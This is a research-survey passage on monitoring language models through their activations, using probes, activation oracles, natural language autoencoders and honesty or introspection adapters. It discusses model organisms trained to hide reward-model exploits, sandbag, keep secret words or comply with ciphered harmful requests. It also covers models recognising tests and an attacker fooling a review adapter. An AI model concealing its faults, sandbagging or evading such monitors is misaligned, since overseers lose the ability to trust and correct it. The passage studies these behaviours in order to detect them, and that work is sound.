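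In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI followed each passage with a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" They then trained a linear probe on GPT-4o's activation at the last token, where the model was about to answer yes or no. This method, which they call prompted probing, worked best about three quarters of the way through the model's layers.

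In these experiments, Tillman and Mossing turned each chat into plain text, placed it in a new user message and ran the model on it from the start instead of continuing from a live cache. Because this is a second pass, the live run would be unaffected even without causal attention. Causal attention still saves a lot of computation when the monitor has many questions. Checking a 2,000-token conversation for ten kinds of content, with 40 tokens per question, takes 2,000 + 10 × 40 = 2,400 tokens of processing if the questions come at the end. If each question also has an introduction before the passage, the model must process the passage ten times, for a total of more than 20,000 tokens. The introduction improved detection only slightly.

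The tests covered harassment, violence, wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes did better than plain probes on the last token, especially with few labelled examples. In all four comparisons where the test passages differed from the training passages, for instance in language, prompted probes did at least as well as plain ones. GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers were a strong baseline on most tasks, but the probes outperformed them with enough training data, and every kind of probe did far better on the factual questions. The test sets were not large; the one for harassment had 149 positive passages and 373 negative ones.

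An appended question is unreliable without a trained probe. Krishna and colleagues added a question after the processed text, reused the KV cache and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On Qwen2.5-7B, this gave an AUC of 0.64 on Summedits and 0.57 on harmful responses, compared with 0.83 and 0.90 for a linear head that used no question. On Gemma, the question scored higher than the linear head on Summedits, 0.78 to 0.70.

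The question probably helps by gathering information into one place. A plain probe on the last token depends on what the model has already collected there, but when a question about violence is added, the attention layers can bring in relevant information from earlier tokens. Tillman and Mossing also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They took the highest value of each entry over all tokens and trained a probe on those values. With enough labelled data, this did about as well as prompted probing without needing a question, and combining the two methods brought no substantial gain. Most of the useful information seems to have been in the activations of the earlier tokens already. However, the autoencoder needed a lot of training, with 136 billion tokens in the first stage alone.

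A question does carry a risk that a plain probe avoids by adding no tokens. The same weights write and judge the text, so if training had led the model to cover for its own unsafe outputs, the question could trigger that behavior. Tillman and Mossing take their good results on wrong answers as a sign that this is not yet a problem. The evidence is weak because GPT-4o was under no known pressure to collude, and they call for tests on models that have learned to deceive as monitors.

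### Decoders that answer questions

A decoder's output is text, whereas a probe with a question attached still gives only a score. The decoder is usually a copy of the monitored model, fine-tuned to accept an activation where it would normally process a token. Inserting the activation is a write, but only to the decoder's own run, so it does not affect the user's answer.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder to answer questions about the activations of Llama-3-8B. In one example, a prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate and then asks what colour the sky is. They saved the activations at layer 15, inserted them at the bottom of the decoder, and trained it to answer questions such as "How will the assistant speak?" The training set has 16,732 items of this kind. If the decoder always received the activations of the pirate instruction, it could learn just to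 repeat the instruction, so they often supplied only the activations of the question about the sky. These hold traces of the instruction because the question's tokens attended to it.

Their main comparison used facts about people, countries and companies. For example, the decoder had to name LeBron James's sport from the activations for a phrase about him. The decoder was right 70% of the time on average across six kinds of fact, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes, a method that inserts the activation into a copy of the model without extra training. Linear probes were more accurate than the decoder only on the positions that athletes play, at 76% compared with 65%. Pan and colleagues took the probe results from earlier work.

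These numbers do not show that the activations contained the answers, because a decoder that recovers "Italy" from an activation can supply "euro" from its own weights, which a linear probe cannot do. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with large probes, but it is far worse here because a language model can work out much more than a probe with one hidden layer.

A second experiment addressed part of this problem. A hidden instruction told the model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists, and the decoder received only the activations of the user's requests. The requests were the same for every scientist, so their text didn't reveal which one the model was playing. The decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which had the whole visible conversation, including the model's replies. With an easier list of famous people and fictional characters, the lead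 was 2.7 points. Here the decoder did extract information that was missing from the text of the requests, but a chatbot's developer already has the hidden instruction and wouldn't need a decoder to find it.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a decoder that could handle any question. They trained it on about a million examples, which mixed the questions from LatentQA with yes-or-no classification and a task that needs no labels, predicting the words just before or after the text that the activations came from. To insert a vector v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h after the second layer, scaled to the same length:

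h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

If h has length 5 and v has length 80, the oracle adds a vector of length 5 in the direction of v. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and the scaling lets the oracle accept them all. Training took fairly little compute, at 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for one with 70 billion.

They tested the oracles on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known, often hidden, behaviour for testing auditing methods. Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, and the secret word appeared nowhere in the prompts. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a model that followed encoded instructions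 and concealed them, the corresponding scores were 59% and 52%. The oracles equalled or beat the best competing method on three of four auditing tasks. The competitors included methods with no access to activations, such as having the model complete a sentence that begins "The secret is".

### Whether the answer comes from the activation

An oracle can give a correct answer by reconstructing the text around the activation and answering from that text alone, as anyone with the transcript could. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call this text inversion. The oracle's training encourages it, since about 600,000 of the million examples consist of predicting neighbouring words.

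To control for text inversion, they compared activations from identical words in different situations. They gave Qwen3-32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and picked out 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its reasoning on both versions. An oracle that used more than the words should have given different answers for the two versions. The oracle gave the same answer about whether anything was missing in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact. The test assumes that Qwen had itself computed that something was missing, since otherwise the activations would not have differed in the relevant way.

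In other tests, the oracle produced 10 and 12 for arithmetic problems regardless of the true answer. It reached an AUC of only 0.60 at detecting whether a user's stated preference had swayed the model, in a sample of just 20 cases. It did better at detecting steering. When the researchers added a weak vector for talking like a pirate, the oracle's answers changed before the text visibly did.

A decoder can also answer from its own knowledge. Qwen3 models avoid some topics that are politically sensitive in China, and an oracle that started as a copy of Qwen3 had learned the same facts about those topics. When Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle what the model was hiding, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every future evaluation of an oracle include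 a run without activations and a task that text inversion cannot help with.

Some of the people who had built and criticised the first oracles then tried to improve them. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) split a model's reasoning in two and wrote new training questions about the second half, giving the oracle activations only from the first. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half. They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers at once. On their new benchmark, where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new oracles also did considerably better on the benchmark's check with identical words from different contexts.

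Bauer and colleagues attribute much of the earlier failure on swayed answers to a badly placed threshold. On a similar task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "no", yet its AUC was 0.83 when they compared the logits of "yes" and "no". This is a good reason to report AUC, but a bad threshold can't fully explain the earlier result, which was already an AUC. Unless Jakkli and colleagues computed their AUC from bare yes-or-no answers, the difference must come from the task, the model or the tiny sample.

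Invented answers remain common, and the simplest defence is to ask several times. On the Taboo task, one oracle named the right word 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions still had one. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence on secret words and found that agreement over twenty samples was the best calibrated for free-text answers. If the person asking can list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one works better. Repeated sampling can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time, such as answering 10 to every arithmetic problem.

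When the target is known in advance, an oracle seems to have no advantage over a probe. Oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on single tasks consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. Oracles are more useful for open questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning. On these questions, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from a single activation and 2.10 from the last fifty, better than Qwen3-8B scored with the full text.

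The choice of starting weights may also matter. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that an oracle built from a secret-keeping model rarely recovers that model's own secret word. An auditor who suspects a model of concealing something might therefore do better to build the oracle from an earlier version of that model.

### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and the oracles learn from questions with known answers, and for most of what an activation contains nobody knows the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without them. Their autoencoder, developed at Anthropic, consists of two language models. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards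 the verbaliser when ĥ comes close to h. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²)/(average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it recovers h perfectly. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in early experiments some runs ended in garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training the verbaliser on summaries that Claude wrote, and by penalising it for drifting far from that style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly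 worse.

A readable description can be false even when the right activation can be reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation accurately. If the verbaliser wrote "a wedding" for every activation about chemistry, the reconstructor could learn to map "a wedding" to chemistry, and the measured error would be low.

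Errors of detail are common. On a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the text and found that statements about its general theme were right more often than names and quotations. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also right more often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the effect on reconstruction is a poor test of any single sentence. These results don't directly test claims about what the model is computing, which can't be checked against a text.

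Interventions give some evidence about whether the explanations are accurate. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the previous line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that point. The rhyme changed to fit the mouse in about half the attempts.

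Another experiment avoided naming the desired output. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference made odd numbers much more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link to the choice, but they point out that the edit might act like an added instruction and need not reveal a belief the model already had. The setup was also fragile, since the effect of the reward did not appear when the researchers tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public interface. Both experiments wrote to the model's activations only during test runs, so they don't affect the autoencoder's status as a read-only monitor.

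### Unspoken signs of a test

The autoencoders' most important use so far has been in checking safety tests. If a model behaves well only because it has computed that it is being tested, the result doesn't show how it would behave outside a test, and its text may not reveal the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts of Opus 4.6 from 16 evaluations, generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each reply, and flagged a transcript if any explanation referred to a test. In 10 of the evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model's text never mentioned being tested.

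Checking 50 tokens per transcript creates more chances for a false alarm, so the result should be compared with real use. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure also moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested. It fell or stayed level in all eleven evaluations they tried when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone in a laboratory.

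Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that merely encodes artificial wording would respond to all these changes in the same way. They are right that the experiments don't establish a belief. Detecting artificial wording is still useful for checking whether a test resembles real use, and the measure works well enough to compare one test with another. It can't be used to estimate how often a model treats a conversation as a test.

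Researchers could also append a question asking the model whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the autoencoder. When the model answers an appended question, it has access to the whole conversation and can draw a conclusion that it had not drawn while it was responding. The verbaliser gets only one activation, so it has less to reason from. Asking the model also relies on it to answer honestly. The researchers suggest that the verbaliser's output may be more honest because training rewards it for describing the activation fully, but they have not shown this.

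They also tested the autoencoder in an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. This version exploited those biases and concealed it. An AI agent equipped with the autoencoder could trace the behavior to the supposed biases without access to the training data, which agents with sparse autoencoders did not reliably manage. The autoencoder had been trained on generic text, and starting it from the suspect model's weights did not prevent it from working here. The researchers needed inside knowledge to choose the layer. They used one just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located the relevant information there. An autoencoder two thirds of the way up never mentioned reward models.

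Auditors often have to examine fine-tuned copies of a model without the resources to train a new autoencoder for each one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers unchanged to twelve Taboo models, and the secret word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and verbalised the difference, which recovered the word for most of the models they tried.

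Researchers are also trying to reduce the number of invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, replaced the single reconstructed activation with a distribution over all the activations that fit an explanation. This slowed the growth of false claims during training without making the explanations less useful. In a direct comparison, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that monitors were somewhat better at identifying the true account of an activation from an autoencoder's explanation than from an oracle's answer. The oracle's answers were also no better than the explanations for detecting whether a model had followed a hint.

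Autoencoders take too much computation for routine monitoring. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens, while a side network scores the same transcript using around 1% of the model's own computation. An auditor therefore has to choose a few tokens to explain and may miss the relevant ones. In one evaluation of whether a model will resort to blackmail, Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested more often than the autoencoder detected it. The replies were thousands of tokens long, so 50 randomly chosen tokens mostly missed the passage about being tested. Even the explanations for tokens right beside that passage did not mention a test.

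## Adapters that change a second pass of the model

An appended question asking the model to judge its answer is unreliable if training has taught the model to conceal its faults, because the same weights produce both the answer and the judgment. A LoRA adapter can change the weights for the judgment only. The developer keeps the adapter off while the model answers the user, then switches it on for a second pass over the finished conversation. The adapter writes only to that second pass, so access to the live run stays read-only as long as the system deletes all of the adapter's results before the user's next message.

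The developer still has to choose where in the second pass the adapter starts. If it starts after the last token of the answer, as in Oldfield and colleagues' monitor, the monitor works from the activations that the live run computed. If it starts at the first token, the model processes the whole conversation again with changed weights, and the monitor works from activations that never occurred in the live run.

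### Split Personality Training

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tested both designs. After the model answers, their system adds a special token and an instruction to review the answer honestly. With the adapter on, the model writes a short review that ends with a verdict of PASS or FAIL. They call the model in this state the "honest persona".

Training the adapter required correct reviews, which are hard to get because nobody can look up why a model answered as it did. The researchers therefore caused the misbehaviour themselves. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a neutral system prompt and a biased one designed to produce a particular fault. If the task was to comment on a user's essay, for example, the biased prompt might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user. The model answered under one of the prompts, and Claude, which had access to both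 prompts, wrote the review. Filtering left 28,321 examples from six models on eleven topics, including sycophancy, jailbreaks and made-up statistics.

The main test used a model organism based on Llama-3.3-70B. Like the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in the auditing game described earlier, it had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to hide this. One is a bias towards answers that mention a country's population in brackets. The biases are fictional, so an outside reader has little reason to suspect such an answer. Half of the test answers exploited a bias.

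Dietz and colleagues trained some adapters on answers from ordinary Llama and others on answers from the organism itself. For the organism's answers, they left out all four topics related to reward hacking. In the masked versions, the adapter has no effect on tokens before the special token, both in training and in use.

| Reviewer | Source of training answers | Exploits caught | Clean answers passed | Overall |
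|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism, no adapter | none | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama, no adapter | none | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter without mask | ordinary Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter without mask | organism | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Adapter with mask | ordinary Llama | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Adapter with mask | organism | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The mask lowered overall accuracy in both settings, through missed exploits in one and false alarms in the other. When the training answers came from ordinary Llama, the masked adapter missed 22% of the exploits, compared with 3.4% for the unmasked one. When they came from the organism itself, the masked adapter caught as many exploits as the unmasked one but flagged 22% of the clean answers instead of 4.4%. A stricter threshold might remove some of those false alarms, but an output of only PASS or FAIL has no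 threshold to adjust.

Each of these adapters comes from a single training run, because training at this size is expensive, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs. Dietz and colleagues also tried two to four instructions for each adapter and reported the best. For adapters trained on the organism's answers, the choice of instruction changed accuracy by up to 9 percentage points, about as much as the mask did. The mask probably reduces accuracy, since accuracy was lower with it in both comparisons, but the size of the reduction can't be determined from these results.

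### Why the mask might cost accuracy

Without the mask, an adapter can change the keys of the tokens in the conversation. Dietz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that it might learn to amplify directions linked to misbehaviour, which the review's queries could then pick up. Greenewald and colleagues give a similar reason why their masked adapters sometimes need a higher rank. An ordinary adapter can store the information a task needs in the keys and values while the model processes the text, but a masked one has to find it in keys and values that it can't change.

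Information in an earlier token's activation can be unavailable to later tokens. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) if the model added a phrase to exploit a bias and (3, 0) if it did not, and an attention head computes both its key and its value from the first coordinate alone. The key is 3 and the value is the same in both cases, so no later query can distinguish them through this head. An unmasked adapter can add the second coordinate to the key, which makes it 4 in the first case and 3 in the second. A masked adapter will often be able to distinguish the cases anyway, because a real model has many heads in many layers, and information that one head drops may be available through another.

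An unmasked adapter also has more computation available. It can use every layer at every token of the conversation to prepare for the review, whereas a masked adapter can act only at the tokens of the instruction and the review.

Dietz and colleagues propose a hybrid that might combine the advantages of both. It would reserve a small fraction of the model's neurons for the honest persona and keep them inactive in the live run. In the second pass, the adapter would change only these neurons during the conversation, and they would receive information from the main neurons without sending any back. Krishna and colleagues built side networks with the same one-way flow. Nobody has reported building the hybrid.

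Dietz and colleagues say that the honest persona has access to the main model's latent states, but this is strictly true only with the mask. The unmasked adapters that scored 96.0% worked from recomputed activations. This doesn't matter much for catching exploits, but it makes the review weaker evidence about what the model computed while it was answering.

### Activated LoRA and the KV cache

The masked design needs much less compute because it can reuse the KV cache from the live run. Suppose a conversation has 10,000 tokens, and the instruction and verdict together have 50. A masked adapter processes only those 50 tokens, and its attention layers compare about half a million pairs of tokens. An unmasked adapter processes all 10,050 tokens and compares about 50 million pairs. As with appended questions, the compute saved grows with the number of checks.

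Greenewald and colleagues timed their masked design, Activated LoRA, on seven models with up to 14 billion parameters. With adapters that wrote 16-token evaluations, it ran up to 35 times as fast as ordinary LoRA. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) later built Activated LoRA into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* reports speedups of up to 58 times for the whole evaluation and more than 100 times for its first token.

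vLLM normally labels cached keys and values with the identity of the adapter that was on, so that no other adapter or model uses them by mistake. Li and colleagues removed the label for tokens before the activation point. The sharing works in both directions. If a masked adapter checks a prompt before the model answers, the model can start from the cache that the adapter's pass created. The keys and values should be the same as the model's own, but a bug in the mask could then change the user's answer.

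Greenewald and colleagues found much less loss of accuracy than Dietz and colleagues did. Across seven tasks and four models, after a search over ranks and learning rates, the median difference between masked and ordinary adapters was zero, and the mean was 0.6 points in favour of ordinary ones. But individual results varied widely. On Llama-3.1-8B, the masked adapter scored 35% and the ordinary one 86% at making small changes to Hindi sentences, while at writing questions about social situations the masked adapter scored 89% and the ordinary one 52%. With results this uneven, an average could hide a moderate effect in either direction.

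Their tests on monitoring tasks are more useful here. The masked adapter caught 86.3% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, with a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. The ordinary adapter caught 89.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. Both adapters also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 9, how likely the model's answer was to be right. The average error was 0.49 for the masked adapter and 0.50 for the ordinary one. Li and colleagues mention that the masked adapter does slightly worse on more complex tasks, such as those that need several tokens of output. That may help explain the larger loss in Split Personality Training, where the adapter writes a whole review before its verdict. The masked design is the sensible default when a monitor only has to give a long conversation a short label.

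### Knowledge of the answer and knowledge of the training

One of the reviews includes the words "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically", and many mention a fictional Oxford study connected with the biases. None of the adapters' training examples contained any of the biases, so these details must have come from the organism's own weights.

It is less clear that the reviews depend on how the organism produced a particular answer. An honest version of the organism could write such reviews by reading the answer as an outsider would and comparing it with the biases it had learned about. Dietz and colleagues also switched the adapter on in an empty conversation, where there was no answer to review and so no live run to draw on. The model still often listed biases from memory, such as asking German speakers for tips and paying Chinese speakers excessive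 compliments.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the same problem about an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices with randomly assigned preferences. The models' reports of how heavily they weighted each attribute correlated with the weights behind their choices, at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training could not guess the weights, and the reports came from separate conversations, so the models couldn't have worked them out from their earlier choices. But training might have given the models a stored fact about their preferences, which they retrieved without monitoring any decision. A stored fact is just as useful to an auditor who wants a list of a model's faults, but it isn't enough to explain why the model gave one particular answer.

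The comparison with ordinary Llama, which caught 46.1% of the exploits, doesn't distinguish between these possibilities either, because ordinary Llama had neither the organism's knowledge nor any training in writing reviews. A fairer comparison would give ordinary Llama its own review adapter, and perhaps also a list of the biases. If it then caught as many exploits as the organism, the organism's activations would have added nothing beyond the list.

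Dietz and colleagues tried to estimate how much the reviews depend on a model's own reasoning. They trained Gemma-3-12B to review either its own answers or answers from Qwen3-14B. In the test they swapped the system prompts, so that an answer written under a biased prompt appeared under a neutral one and vice versa. The swap lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for Gemma's own answers and by 4.5 points for Qwen's. Gemma has no access to the reasoning behind Qwen's answers, so Dietz and colleagues attribute 4.5 points to surface cues and the other 4.7 to Gemma's access to its own reasoning. They call this split approximate, and the two sets of answers may also differ in other ways.

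On Qwen3-14B, the adapter judged 90.6% of answers correctly on topics left out of its training, compared with 81.0% for linear probes, and 93.9% on familiar topics, compared with 88.2%. But the adapters were very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless they had been trained on that topic. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, which would leave the adapter nothing to detect. A developer who wants to catch invented facts therefore can't rely on a general honesty adapter.

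A user can also attack the review, because the adapter processes whatever the user wrote. When an automated attacker tried only to make the main model produce harmful content, the review never wrongly passed an answer in 30 attempts. When the attacker targeted the review itself, it succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding a sentence about being jailbroken to the review instruction stopped all 50 further attempts on a Qwen model, but similar sentences had no effect with a Gemma model.

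### From weight differences to introspection adapters

An adapter can also make a model describe what it has learned in general, without reviewing an answer. The adapter is on from the first token. The auditor asks a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and the user never sees the reply.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced diff interpretation tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each with its own hidden topic. One copy, for instance, brought up professional basketball only if the user's message began with a certain code. They then trained a single adapter to make every copy name its topic. Copy i runs with the weights W + Δᵢ + A, where W is the original model's weights, Δᵢ is the weight change that gave the copy its behaviour, and A is the adapter. Training adjusts only A. Since A is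 the same for all copies, any systematic difference between their replies has to come from Δᵢ.

Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others with new topics. Another language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the hidden topic. Replies with the adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the copies directly and 1.38 for asking them twenty ordinary questions. The adapter still averaged 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in the adapter's training. A second adapter learned to summarise news stories that a model had trained on, but each adapter was essentially useless at the other's task.

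In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger models and more varied training to obtain much broader reports. They built nearly 700 altered models in eight categories. Some mentioned tidal pools in every context, some introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling, and some answered maths questions correctly only if given a password. They first gave the adapter ordinary training on true descriptions of these behaviours. Then they had it describe models it had not yet trained on, scored its reports, and trained it further to make accurate reports more likely than inaccurate ones.

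Their main test used 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each model was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or promoting a country's interests, and not to confess to it. The 56 models cover every combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of training in the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent chats with a model, uses whatever auditing tool it has and succeeds if any of up to ten guesses about the behaviour is right.

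With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues raised this to 59% by giving it an introspection adapter. The next-best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, reached 53%, and the best white-box tool, activation oracles, reached 44%. The lead over the next-best tool is useful but modest for a benchmark with only 14 behaviours. The scoring also suits a tool that produces many false leads, because an attempt can include nine wrong guesses and still count as a success.

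Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a tool's usefulness to the agent can differ a lot from its accuracy in isolation. Agents often tried a good tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat, and some followed false positives instead of better leads. The introspection adapter elicited at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models (89%), so the agent often failed to use evidence that the adapter could produce.

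The adapter also worked on behaviours far from its training. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, from training data that looked harmless or was encrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed the adapter's reports on each model into five guesses, and one of the five was right in 57.8% of trials. The reports described compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. On the same reward-hacking organism Dietz and colleagues had used, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. It never brought out the aim behind them, to get high scores from the reward model.

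### Revealing a behaviour or inventing one

Every altered model used to train the introspection adapter had an odd behaviour to report, so the adapter could learn to report one whenever it was asked. It did produce many false reports in Shenoy and colleagues' tests. When they applied it to the original Llama, which had none of the implanted behaviours, many of its reports described behaviours from the training set.

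The training set also affects the rate of correct reports. When Shenoy and colleagues added models with harmless roles to it, such as a careful medical expert, the average rate on the misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The AuditBench models had not changed, so an auditor can't take the frequency of a report as a direct measure of what a model has learned.

The hardest case was sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In an earlier auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute, ten detection methods failed to reliably identify two sandbagging models. With the introspection adapter on, 33.0% of these models' responses claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such claim raises the probability that the model is sandbagging from 10% to only about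 19%.

Even that may be too generous. The reports mostly followed the form of the training examples. Some described a model that answered questions about current events wrongly unless the user gave a password, but neither model behaved that way. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless Llama models to compare with, and the two sandbagging models may share incidental features with the ones in the training set. They don't claim to have shown that the adapter detects sandbagging, and the result is little more than a reason to test a model further.

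The best evidence that the adapters draw out knowledge the model already has comes from very small ones. On Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter with one fixed vector added at a single layer, and the model reported its behaviour correctly 2.38 times as often as it did unaided. A single vector is too small to hold a translation from hundreds of possible weight changes into English. The altered model must therefore have already been able to describe its behaviour, and the vector only triggered that ability. A rank-1 adapter at one layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance.

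However, the same push could make a model more willing to confess to anything. Suppose a vector doubles the rate of true confessions in altered models and also doubles the rate of false ones in an unaltered model. The auditor would get twice as many confessions, but each would be no more believable than before. The success rate on altered models therefore has to be read alongside the rate of false confessions in models with nothing to confess.

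Kutsyk and Zieliński made this comparison in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026). They used eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without, and asked each version 100 questions, five times each. A question counted as a hit if any of the five replies described the behaviour. This measure is lenient, because a method whose replies are right only 13% of the time would score about 50%.

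The introspection adapter's failures were hard to predict. Its hit rate was 1.00 on a model that inserted French phrases and 0.00 on one that switched entirely to French. On the model that switched to French and another that phrased its replies as requests for cooperation, at least 99% of the adapter's replies confidently described a false behaviour. The hit rate also depended on the fine-tuning method, which an auditor rarely controls. When Kutsyk and Zieliński trained the phrase-inserting behaviour into the model with a larger adapter, the hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10.

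Their own method trains a new reporting adapter for each suspect model and needs that model's fine-tuning data. They run the suspect model on its fine-tuning prompts and on ordinary prompts, and subtract the average activations to get a behaviour direction v. Part of the adapter's training loss is

max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)),

averaged over eight layers, which pushes each activation h towards v until the cosine between them reaches 0.2. Other terms keep the model describing the behaviour in English, because without them the push can make it act the behaviour out. When they removed the ordinary language-modelling term, 498 of 500 replies from the French-switching model were in French.

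This method averaged a hit rate of 0.66 across the eight models, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and reduced the share of replies with invented behaviours from 59% to 29%. Human raters' labels also showed a reduction, but a smaller one, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. But the method scored only 0.13, compared with 0.33 for the introspection adapter, on a model that began to bring up German nationalism after being trained to answer numbers with the former names of German cities.

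Pushing a model's activations towards a behaviour while asking the model about that behaviour could easily cause the model to report it. Kutsyk and Zieliński ran three controls that address this problem.

They applied both methods to the version with no hidden behaviour, which had learned only to give thorough answers. It mentioned this trait on 55% of the questions without any adapter, on 72% with their adapter and on 36% with the introspection adapter, where most of its other replies described invented quirks. To test whether the push alone was enough to produce a confession about French, they also replaced v with a randomly rotated version that had the same length at every layer and the same angles between layers. The rotated version gave no correct reports in 500 replies.

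The most convincing control used versions of the French-switching model saved at five stages of training, with a reporting adapter trained for each on the same data. The hit rate was at most 0.08 at the two stages where the model rarely or never switched to French, and above 0.50 once the switching was well established. The fine-tuning prompts were in English, so French could enter v only after the model had learned to prepare a French reply. The report therefore reflected what the model had learned, not just the data.

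They ran this last control on only one behaviour, and it would be harder to interpret on others. For example, one of their models adds poison to fish recipes. Its fine-tuning prompts are about recipes, so even an untrained model would give a v that contains the topic of cooking. A report about recipes would therefore prove nothing, though a report about poison would still be informative.

Kutsyk and Zieliński also tried Split Personality Training on the French-switching model, with an adapter trained on the public examples for Qwen3-14B. Its output counted as a hit on 44 of 100 questions. When they required a hit to mention French or France, that fell to zero, while their own method's score fell only from 90 to 85. The reviews contained admissions of things like "hidden behavioral patterns", which is vague enough to match almost any hidden behaviour, so a lenient judge can count them as discoveries.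 The comparison was preliminary, and Split Personality Training wasn't designed for questions of this kind.

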